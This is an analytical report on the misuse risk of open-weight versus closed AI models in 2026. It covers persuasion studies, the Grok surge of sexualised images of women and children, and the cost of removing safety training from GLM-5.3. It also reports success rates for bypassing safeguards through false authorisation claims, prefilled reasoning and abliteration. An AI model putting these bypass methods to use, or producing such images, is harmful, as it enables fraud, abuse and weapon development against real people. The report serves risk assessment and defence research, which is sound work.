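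If filtering does work, an open model with its biology knowledge removed could be a good surrogate for a closed model. Like a small model trained on the closed model's answers, it would resemble the closed model but be of little direct use to someone seeking a weapon. Nobody appears to have tested whether attacks developed on a filtered model carry over as well as those developed on an unfiltered one.

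## For which harms are open models already enough?

Some tasks in hacking and biology are hard for open models, but many other crimes require much less of a model. A harm has a low capability threshold if a model well behind the best closed ones can already give an offender all the help they need. The usual candidates are phishing, mass propaganda, simple malicious code and fake sexual images. A harm with a low threshold can still be severe. Sexual images of children are among the gravest of these harms and may need only an ordinary image generator.

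On a very easy task, even a much stronger model has almost no advantage. By CAISI's formula, a closed model with a 400-point lead succeeds 99.9% of the time on a task that the open model completes 99% of the time. At equal cost, jailbreaking the closed model would be worthwhile only if the jailbreak preserved more than 99% of its success rate.

### Fraud and simple malicious code

In phishing, an offender sends messages posing as a bank, employer or friend to get a password or a payment. Open models can write these messages, but a scam that runs as a long conversation is harder because the model has to answer the target's doubts and stay consistent. The closest evidence on whether open models can carry on such a conversation comes from experiments on political persuasion.

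People used early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, from late 2022 and early 2023, to write simple malicious code (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, *Beyond Release*, 2025). The open model Kimi K2.6 scores about 25 points higher on Epoch AI's index than GPT-4, the leading model of that period, so it can presumably write anything those chatbots could.

That doesn't extend to code that has to get past a strong defence, as Kimi K3's failure on all 41 browser flaws showed. Defences also change. If email filters became much better at recognising machine-written fraud, for instance, a fraudster might need a stronger model.

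### Propaganda in single messages

Much propaganda consists of single messages, such as posts, comments and leaflets. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) used 24 models of very different sizes to write 720 messages on 10 US political issues, and tested them in a randomised experiment with 25,982 people. Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank quickly as size increased, and the best models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller.

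The larger models' advantage seemed to come entirely from writing coherently and staying on topic. Once an open model can do both, extra ability adds little, so a propagandist who wants leaflets has no reason to jailbreak a closed model.

### Persuasion in conversation

A conversation gives a stronger model more chances to use its ability. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a project involving UK AISI and several universities, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated a political position on a 100-point scale, discussed it with one of 19 models instructed to argue for it, then rated it again. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that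 had no persuasive conversation.

To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave open models of very different sizes the same basic training in conversation. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to build a model added about 1.8 points. Among models that companies had trained with their own methods, size had no reliable effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing.

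The researchers then tried to make small models more persuasive. The method that worked used a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's opinion. At each turn the main model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough for a personal computer, from about six points to about nine. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

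The open models in Hackenburg's experiment became more persuasive with the help of a closed model. Fine-tuning them on successful conversations did not reliably make them more persuasive. The improvement came from the reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than Hackenburg's conclusion, in an announcement by the University of Oxford (2025), that very small, widely available models can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as huge proprietary ones. A propagandist using only open models would need a substitute for the reward model, and data on how real people responded.

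The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version. It reached almost 12 points, so the small model had about three-quarters of the March version's effect. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments. But a propagandist can choose a much larger open model. In the test environments of *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), the open model DeepSeek-R1 was among the strongest persuaders, alongside GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

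Prompting is an easier way to make a model more persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Models that made more factual claims were generally more persuasive but also less accurate, which may not matter to a propagandist. About 30% of the claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive set-ups, compared with 16% on average.

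### AI against expert persuaders

The newer models are better at this than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from AISI and Oxford that first appeared in June, compared closed models with several groups of human persuaders. The humans could earn cash prizes of up to £1,000, except the ordinary online workers, who could earn £10. This table shows how much each group changed opinions, and how much more AI changed them.

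| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | Additional effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

In another experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

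Hackenburg and colleagues tested no open models, but their explanation for the AI's lead over the debaters probably applies to open models too. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Open models can also write long replies quickly on suitable hardware. They may still be less persuasive, since Claude Opus 4.6 consistently did best even among the closed models.

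*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports similar differences in two experiments with 19,145 people. On one immigration question, a campaign video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, Grok 4 by 18.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 22.4. Grok 4, the weakest chatbot, beat the video by 5.3 points and trailed Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest, by 3.6. An open model somewhat behind the best closed ones might therefore replace campaign advertising well enough. But a conversation takes longer than a video of 30 to 60 seconds, which may account for some of the chatbots' advantage.

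*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people. It pooled earlier studies, many of which probably used weaker models.

In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the closed models agreed to argue the assigned side in every conversation. So a propagandist who wants ordinary political argument doesn't need to jailbreak a closed model either. Closed models might refuse requests for incitement or fabricated news more often, and a developer may notice a large operation and ban its accounts.

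AI's effect also faded, and had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Lasting influence would probably take repeated conversations, and outside a paid survey it is hard to get people to have even one. A better model does little to change that. In December 2025, AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* reported little evidence that anyone was using such AI systems to persuade people maliciously at scale.

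### Sexual images

To make a fake sexual image, an offender needs a photo and software that can alter it convincingly. Such software existed well before 2026. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) cites research that the forum Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. People without technical skill could get such images from apps that put a simple interface on an image model. Solaiman and colleagues report that people have used these apps against children, and that some of the users were children. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, describes a post on X that invited people to see a neighbour or a girl they knew without clothes.

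Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between a model's availability and its accessibility. A model is available once its weights are public, but for many people it becomes accessible only when someone provides a simple way to use it. The distinction matters less for offenders who can run an image model on their own machines. No provider can see or refuse their requests, so they need neither a jailbreak nor a closed model to make sexual images of children.

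Offenders have still used closed services to make child sexual abuse images. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet, found that people had used the Grok app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

### The Grok surge

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a closed service with an account on the social network X. When the surge began, any X user could ask it to alter a picture, and it posted the result publicly. Newswav reports that X introduced a feature for altering real photos on 29 December 2025. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photos.

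Conger and colleagues counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted from 31 December to 8 January, 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Estimates of how many were sexual vary. Conger and colleagues used AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from a slightly longer period and extrapolated the results to about 4.6 million images. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers an earlier sample, starting on 25 December.

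| Estimate by | Share of images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | At least 41% sexualised images of women | 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | 65% sexualised images of men, women or children | 3.0 million in 11 days |
| AI Forensics | 53% with people in minimal clothing | None |

CCDH's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children. CCDH also counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and couldn't tell whether they had consented or whether the original photo was already sexual, so its total is not a count of victims. It identified 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated 23,000 overall. If it classified them correctly, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

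On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation to users who paid for premium features, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week, X stopped Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's app and website still produced sexual content in private. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that the UK regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X in January.

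Other tools could already make such images without Grok, but far more people made them publicly once they could do it by replying to a post. Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, told Conger and colleagues that earlier tools never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. When two tools give users what they want, users choose the cheaper and easier one, and even a little effort may deter a casual user. The drop in images after X began charging fits that explanation, though some users may have moved to the app, where researchers couldn't count the images.

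Convenience was probably not the only cause of the surge. xAI had offered a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content since August 2025, according to TechSpot, but the surge came only after the new feature and Musk's post, so publicity and imitation may have contributed as much as convenience.

The surge also doesn't show how much new abuse Grok caused, because nobody knows how many similar images people were making privately with other tools. Mr. Deepfakes is a poor comparison, since it collected explicit videos over years, while many of Grok's images showed people in bikinis.

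The episode also doesn't show how many people would jailbreak a closed model, because Grok did what users asked without a jailbreak. The surge is better evidence about casual users than about determined offenders. Someone who collects sexual images of children has strong reasons to avoid a public account and may accept the trouble of running an open model. A fraudster who expects to make money may accept that trouble too.

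## What does it take to remove an open model's safety training?

When someone runs a language model on their own machine, its safety training is the only barrier to misuse, and they can remove it by training the model further or editing it. Anthropic removed the safety training from GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open models of 2026, for about $4,400. Most attackers don't even need to spend that, because other people publish copies with the safety training already removed.

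### Why refusals are easy to undo

A language model gains most of its knowledge before safety training, and the knowledge needed to answer harmful requests mostly stays in the weights afterwards. Refusal is therefore a fairly shallow behavior, and a little more training can make the model comply instead. Someone who has the weights can also edit them directly to suppress refusals, a technique called abliteration.

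*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on removing safety training. In one, fine-tuning on roughly a hundred examples was enough to undo a model's safety training. In another, even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals, so a company that adapts an open model for customer service could weaken them by accident.

Toh and Jain conclude that safety tests of an original model reveal little about the copies people make from it. Before releasing a model, developers could test an altered copy of it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. However, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done so.

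### What removal costs

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 in computing, according to Toh and Jain. That model has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, while GLM-5.3 has 320 billion. Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 took about 2,200 hours of processor time. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) estimates that this cost roughly $4,400.

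The higher price doesn't show that newer safety training is harder to remove. GLM-5.3 is more than four times the size of the older model, and the teams used different methods. Anthropic's researchers were also new to their method, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı*. Anthropic estimated that a practised team would need closer to 600 hours, or about $1,200.

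Press accounts differ on which model the 2,200 hours refer to. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* attributes them to the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, while Vonk and others attribute them to GLM-5.3 itself. If Tom's Hardware is right, removing the full model's safety training may have cost more. Anthropic's total assumes about $2 per processor hour. At $3.79, the hourly rate Tom's Hardware gives for renting a more powerful processor, 2,200 hours would cost about $8,300. A criminal group that expects to make money from the model could probably afford that.

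An attacker needs to remove a model's safety training only if nobody else has already published a copy without it. Vonk and Kumari both report that altered versions of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of its release. Z.ai had held the weights back for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, which was apparently longer than other people needed to publish copies without refusals.

A copy altered by a stranger may be worse than one made by a skilled team, because the stranger might have damaged the model or left some refusals in place. An attacker can check for damage by running the copy and the original on the same harmless tasks, and can download another copy if the first isn't good enough.

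### How much ability survives

If removing refusals badly damaged an open model, attackers would have more reason to jailbreak a closed one. Dombrowski and colleagues measured the damage in two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models ranged from 0.5 billion parameters to 405 billion for the largest Llama.

They wanted to know how often a model would give a correct answer to a dangerous question, but publishing such questions with their answers would itself be dangerous. Instead, they measured two things separately. For knowledge, they used a set of nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological, chemical and computer attacks. For willingness, they wrote 1,111 openly harmful requests and used another model to judge whether each response complied. They then calculated

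Effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is how much this number rises when someone removes the model's safeguards. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful biology requests. The altered models complied with up to 95%, and their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Dombrowski and colleagues found similar patterns in chemistry and hacking.

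The gap between the original models and those with safety training removed widened as models grew. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. If both complied 95% of the time after their safety training was removed, their effective dangerous capability would be about 0.52 and 0.81. The original models mostly stayed below 0.05 at every size, because larger models knew more but also refused more reliably. A developer that tested only the original models would see almost no increase in danger with scale.

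The formula probably understates how much the gap grows. Each question has four options, so random guessing should get 25% right. After correcting for guesses, 55% accuracy becomes about 40%, and 85% becomes about 80%. The largest model's corrected score is therefore about twice that of the smallest Llama model, rather than one and a half times.

Removing safety training could still make a model worse at writing useful answers. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this with 100 harmless trivia questions that called for written responses. Further training usually lowered the quality of the answers by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Editing the weights directly had almost no effect on quality. They tested direct editing only on models of up to 70 billion parameters, because the largest Llama model was too big for their software on eight high-end processors.

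These tests might miss damage to a model's ability to do long, multi-step tasks, because knowing facts and answering trivia questions are easier than writing an exploit or planning an experiment. The two model families also had fairly basic safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure would be too high if a model answered dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones.

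In Anthropic's test, the original GLM-5.3 refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests. After Anthropic edited the weights, the refusal rate fell to about 3% and 2% on two public sets of harmful requests and 12% on a third, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. Tom's Hardware reports 6%, which is about the average of the three. The edited model did as well as the original on science questions and scored only a few percent lower on some hacking tests.

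A loss that small barely changes an attacker's choice. In Anthropic's exploit test, a jailbroken Mythos Preview had to keep at least 89% of its ability to outperform GLM-5.3. If removing refusals reduced GLM-5.3's success rate by 5%, that threshold would fall to about 85%. Jailbreaks often reduce a model's ability by much more than that, so removing an open model's refusals may well preserve more ability than jailbreaking a closed one. There is less evidence for hacking than for science, however, because ITmedia's account covers only some of the hacking tests.

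### Many attackers don't need to remove anything

Open models often accept hacking tasks without being modified, as GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss did in technical tests. But GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, and CAISI called its performance on safeguards and security mixed.

The difference probably arises because security researchers also routinely write exploits for known flaws, and a test that sets a technical goal gives the model little sign of bad intent. Baptista and Chen, covering the launch of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, report that Z.ai designed its safeguards to separate harmful activity from legitimate uses such as fixing bugs, teaching and authorised security testing.

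A model running on a user's own computer cannot check whether a security test is authorised. If it refuses everyone who claims to be a security tester, it is useless to real testers, but if it accepts the claim, attackers can make it too. A company that hosts a model can ask for proof of identity and review the account's other activity. Z.ai had similar control over GLM-5.3 until it published the weights. Before then, Axios reported, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments.

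Z.ai also described systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but Baptista and Chen cite critics who say such safeguards become harder to enforce after release.

### GLM-5.3 compared with Claude

The most prominent comparison of open and closed safeguards in 2026 came from Anthropic. Fasano and colleagues tried to get GLM-5.3 to carry out harmful hacking tasks in a simulated environment. It refused a direct malicious request, but three simple ways around its safeguards worked in 64% to 100% of runs, with 50 runs of each. This table combines Vonk's account of the methods with the results.

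| Method | GLM-5.3 complied | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim that the task was an authorised exercise | 64% | Refused |
| Supplying the start of the model's own reasoning | 92% | The interface does not allow it |
| Altering the weights | 100% | Outsiders do not have the weights |

Only the first row compares how well the two models' safety training works. In the other two, Claude's advantage comes from its developer limiting what outsiders can access. That advantage matters for preventing misuse, but it would disappear if someone stole Claude's weights, and it doesn't show that Claude's refusals would survive the same treatment.

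Fifty runs are enough to show that the false claim often works on GLM-5.3, though the true rate could be from about 50% to 76%. If Anthropic also ran the test 50 times on Claude, the true rate there could be as high as about 7% even with no successes. The methods were also simple. The *International AI Safety Report* found in 2025 that sophisticated attackers got past closed models' safeguards far more than 7% of the time when they could make several attempts. A fairer comparison would give skilled attackers the same time and budget with each model.

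The percentages measure how often GLM-5.3 went along with a harmful task, not how often it completed one. ITmedia cautions that each figure comes from a different condition, so the 100% does not mean that the model's safeguards always fail. An attacker who uses the easiest method, making a false claim, can expect some refusals. A few more attempts would probably get past many of them, since the attacker has no account that could be banned.

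Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor to its models. Vonk points out that Anthropic said the model was released "without meaningful safeguards" but did not mention Z.ai's two-week delay. He thinks both accounts can be true, since the safeguards Z.ai added turned out to be removable. Anthropic ends its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, a request Vonk thinks could be both sincere and convenient.

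Anthropic's conflict of interest matters most for the comparison with Claude, because Anthropic chose the methods and ran the tests on both sides. It matters less for the finding that refusals can be removed, because outside developers independently published altered copies of GLM-5.3, and Dombrowski and colleagues had found the same in older models from other companies.

### Can open weights resist tampering?

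Some researchers try to make refusals harder to remove. One approach trains a model against simulated tampering, so that further training has less effect on its refusals. Another produces a "self-destructing model", which loses its general ability when someone fine-tunes it for harm. If either worked well, an attacker would have to spend more money or end up with a worse model.

Early tamper-resistant methods did not hold up well. Qi and colleagues re-tested two of them in 2024, and Dombrowski and colleagues cite the results as evidence that such safeguards are fairly brittle. Small changes in how an attacker trained the model could be enough to defeat them.

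Defences against malicious fine-tuning still had weaknesses in 2026. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that they erode as training continues, so an attacker can weaken them by training for longer. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes that defences built to stop fine-tuning remain open to simpler attacks if they leave the harmful knowledge in the model. It also proposes training models to withstand direct edits to their weights, which made both kinds of attack succeed less often. That defence may not survive attackers who have studied it, since earlier defences also looked stronger before other researchers tested them.

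The defences are hard to compare because, according to *TamperBench* (2026), studies differ in the attacks they use, the attackers they consider and how they measure success. A defence can look strong because its developers tested it only against weak attacks. *TamperBench* offers a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models, including some with added defences.

Tamper resistance would have to be very good to change what attackers can get, because one team that defeats it can share the result with everyone else. Suppose a new defence raised the cost of removing safety training from $1,200 to $100,000. Most individuals could no longer do the work themselves, but they could still use a copy from a group that had paid. The defence would delay them until that copy appeared, perhaps for weeks or months instead of days.

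Tamper-resistant refusals would also have no effect on requests that the released model already accepts, including many of the hacking tasks in the tests above.

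## Which costs an attacker more, running an open model or using a hosted one?

An open model's refusals only have to be removed once, and usually someone else has already done it. Running the model costs money every time, and the largest open models need hardware that few people own. An attacker who doesn't want to manage hardware can pay a company to run the open model. If the attacker chooses a closed model instead, most of the time and money goes into getting past its safeguards.

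### The price of tokens

Companies that host models usually charge by the token. When AISI tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, it compared their prices with those of the closed models whose performance they had matched on narrow tasks. In the table, a run is one attempt at the 32-step network attack, using 100 million tokens, and a solved task is a short test that both models passed every time.

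| What the attacker buys | Open model | Closed model | Closed price as a multiple of open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | GLM-5.2: $46 | Opus 4.6: $85 | 1.8 |
| One run | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 | Opus 4.5: $85 | 71 |
| One solved task | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | 2.5 |
| One solved task | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | 45 |

These are estimates based on the developers' advertised prices. AISI did not use the developers' own services to run the open models, so its actual costs may have differed.

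DeepSeek's price works out to just over a cent per million tokens, probably partly because a model reprocesses its history at every step of a long attack, and hosts often charge less for text they have just processed. In early 2025, according to Solaiman and colleagues, DeepSeek charged $0.07 per million tokens for repeated text, $0.27 for new text and $1.10 for text the model generated.

The figures for solved tasks cover only tasks that both models always solve, so they leave out the ones on which the closed model's extra ability would matter. For harder work, the useful figure is

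Cost per success = cost per run / success rate

The best public closed model finished the network attack seven times in ten. If a run cost $85, each completed attack would cost about $121. An open model that finished one time in ten, as Kimi K3 did, would be cheaper only if each run cost less than about $12. DeepSeek V4 Pro costs much less than that, but its average run ended well before the last step, and its low price helps an attacker only if some runs finish.

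Both prices are small compared with what a successful intrusion could earn, so a difference of $39 per run is unlikely to influence an attacker who expects to make thousands of dollars. The difference matters more to someone who makes very many attempts, since 1,000 runs would cost about $85,000 on Opus 4.6 and $1,190 on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold per year for leading models. At that rate, hacking help that costs $85 today would cost $9 to $17 in a year, whether it came from an open or a closed model.

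### Running a very large model on rented machines

Large language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and all of a model's weights normally have to fit in the GPUs' memory. The size of the model therefore determines how much hardware an attacker needs:

Memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Full-precision weights usually take two bytes per parameter. A compressed copy can take one byte or half a byte, often with little loss of quality. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented GPUs at one byte per parameter because Z.ai appeared to offer that version to its own users.

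Kimi K3.1 Pro is available for independent deployment, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in November, but the hardware it needs limits who can run it. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. The actual files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), because Moonshot stores some parts more precisely.

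Nvidia's B300 GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so six could hold the weights. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and servers usually come with eight GPUs. Eight B300s have 2,304 gigabytes, which leaves about 743 for that text. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide from an open-source project for running models, lists eight GPUs of this generation as the minimum for the previous version of the model, which is the same size.

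EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of a B300 at $10.85 an hour on 28 November. Eight would cost $86.80 an hour, or about $2,100 a day. Renting the slightly smaller B200 wouldn't be cheaper, because eight have about 25 gigabytes too little memory to hold the weights and 16 would cost $152 an hour.

Smaller open models need much less hardware. vLLM (2026) found that two B300s could hold compressed versions of DeepSeek's models, which at the time had several hundred billion parameters. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* uses four B200s for a one-trillion-parameter model. The table applies the EconoTimes prices to these set-ups and to NVIDIA's set-up for running Kimi K3 on the older H200.

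| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models of early 2026 | Several hundred billion | 2 B300s | $21.70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 4 B200s | $38.08 |
| Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 8 B300s | $86.80 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 32 H200s | $220.16 |

Actual rents vary a lot. On 12 November, Spheron offered eight B300s for $53.92 an hour on spot terms, so the provider could take them back without notice. CoreWeave, another cloud company, had listed them at $35.84 on spot terms in June. S&P Global Energy notes that prices are hard to compare because they depend on the provider, the type of service and the contract. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that prices have also risen since January 2026, by 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200.

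Renting by the hour is economical only if the machine stays busy. Spheron measured Kimi K3.1 Pro writing 2,073 tokens per second on eight B300s while handling 64 requests at once, which is about 7.5 million tokens an hour. It put the cost at $6.65 per million tokens written, but at $86.80 an hour the cost would be about $11.60. At that hourly rate, an attacker who used only a tenth of the capacity would pay about $116 per million. Spheron rents out GPUs, so it has an interest in making this route look cheap.

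Older hardware can be so slow that its lower price is misleading. Thirty-two H100s can hold Kimi K3, and Spheron's spot price for them was $70.40 an hour. But Spheron cites a test on similar machines in which the model generated 5.8 tokens per second for a single user, so a 10,000-token answer would take almost half an hour.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the larger model, scores 74.7% on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 91.0% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to a table of Moonshot's results in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so a copy stored at one byte per parameter would fit on two B300s. An attacker would pay about four times the rent to gain 20 points with Kimi K3.1 Pro. At equal cost, a jailbroken Opus 5.5 would have to keep more than 82% of its ability to beat Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot published these figures to promote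 its model, and they measure partial progress, not finished exploits.

Setting up a rented machine takes some skill, but the skill isn't rare. Zhang divides attackers' technical ability into five levels and places running one's own copy of a model on the second and changing its weights on the fourth. Providers publish instructions for running large models, and Spheron estimates that setting up Kimi K3 on four servers takes about 50 minutes, most of it spent downloading the weights.

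Solaiman and colleagues point out that renting machines requires an account with a cloud company. The company knows who paid and when, though it may not see what the customer asked the model. Buying the machines avoids that record but costs far more upfront. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that the eight H200s recommended for DeepSeek V3 would cost about $256,000, not including the servers.

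### What fits on a home computer

A gaming computer can run only much smaller models. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that one top gaming GPU, costing less than $2,500, could run open models that matched the best models of any kind from six to 12 months earlier, according to the text of the finding reproduced on Longterm Wiki. Those models had 40 billion parameters or fewer, so Kimi K3.1 Pro is at least 70 times larger.

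Epoch's four measures were two sets of exam-style questions, Artificial Analysis' index, and a website where people vote for the better of two answers. None tests a long attack on a network. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* repeated the finding at the end of that year.

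Epoch does not appear to have updated the estimate since. Its May 2026 analysis put open models of any size four months behind on average. That is a rough lower limit for models that fit on a gaming GPU, because they are a subset of all open models and their lag, measured the same way, cannot be shorter. If the estimate of six to 12 months still held in December 2026, a home computer could run a model that matches, on general tests, the best closed models from some point between December 2025 and June 2026. The later end of that range includes Mythos Preview, but a 40-billion-parameter model seems very unlikely to write exploits as well as Mythos Preview.

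For less demanding harms, few options cost less than running a model on a home computer. Someone who already owns the GPU pays only for electricity and needs no account or permission. A small model is probably enough to write fraudulent messages or propaganda leaflets, so renting eight B300s to run a larger one would add little.

### Paying a company to host the open model

Many companies run open models for customers and charge per token, so an attacker needs no hardware and hardly any skill. According to Thunder Compute, Kimi K3 cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, both from Moonshot and through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives lower prices for the newer K3.1 Pro, $2 and $10.

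Moonshot's $10 is similar to the cost of running a rented machine at full load, and far below the cost of one that is idle most of the time. A host can share the same GPUs among many customers, whereas a lone attacker must pay for all of them.

Some hosts let customers bring their own model. In CoreWeave's service for Kimi K3, the customer uploads the weights and chooses the type of GPU, and CoreWeave handles the deployment. Such a host cannot assume that the model still has the refusals its developer trained into it. Hosts that charge per token usually choose which version to run, so their customers will probably get the official release.

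Using a hosted open model leaves records, much as using a closed one does. The host has the customer's account and payment details, and every request passes through its machines. It could screen those requests, ban the customer or give its logs to the police.

Little is known about whether hosts do this. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service or outside hosts, and it cautioned that results there might differ, especially on safeguards. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused tasks, mostly ones that involved working out how a program worked, but a few retries were enough to get past the refusals. AISI doesn't identify the services it used, and they may have treated a government tester differently from an ordinary customer.

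TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive hacking. CAISI and AISI tested the model before Moonshot published the weights, so they presumably used a service that Moonshot controlled. If so, Moonshot could have blocked the work with system-level safeguards, but it either had none that did so or had turned them off for the testers.

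Licences could require hosts to screen for misuse, but the conditions that Metro Libre describes for Kimi K3.1 Pro are commercial. A company that sells access to the model and has revenue above $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and the largest products must display the model's name. Neither condition would affect a small host that doesn't care what its customers do.

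Even if most hosts screened customers carefully, attackers could look for one that did not, which they cannot do with a closed model. Strict hosts would still deter casual users.

### What safeguards on closed models cost an attacker

Closed models are more expensive per token, but their safeguards are a bigger burden on the attacker. A classifier can stop a long task partway through, so the attacker loses the tokens already paid for and may have to start again. A ban also takes away the attacker's account, and the developer may keep the evidence. Identity checks make a replacement account harder to get, and Zhang notes that Anthropic already has a policy of verifying some Claude users.

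For the most capable models, developers can refuse access to almost everyone. Zhang describes a common pattern in companies' safety policies, in which a model that crosses one threshold goes only to verified users and a model that crosses a higher one may not be released publicly. Nearly all the published policies set thresholds for both hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When access is restricted, an attacker outside the approved group has to infiltrate a trusted organisation or steal its credentials, which is quite different from finding a jailbreak.

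When the public can use a hosted model, an attacker's main expense is the skilled labour needed to jailbreak it. UK AISI's 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. Newer models may take longer. AISI's experts are unusually skilled, so an ordinary criminal would need more time or might never succeed.

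Eight hours of expert work on a jailbreak would cost $1,600 at an assumed $200 an hour, close to the $1,200 that Anthropic estimated a practised team would need to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. But the attacker has to replace the jailbreak each time the developer blocks it. A year of access would cost about $19,200 if each jailbreak lasted a month, and about $83,000 if each lasted a week. Faster detection therefore raises the attacker's costs even if the attacker can always find another jailbreak.

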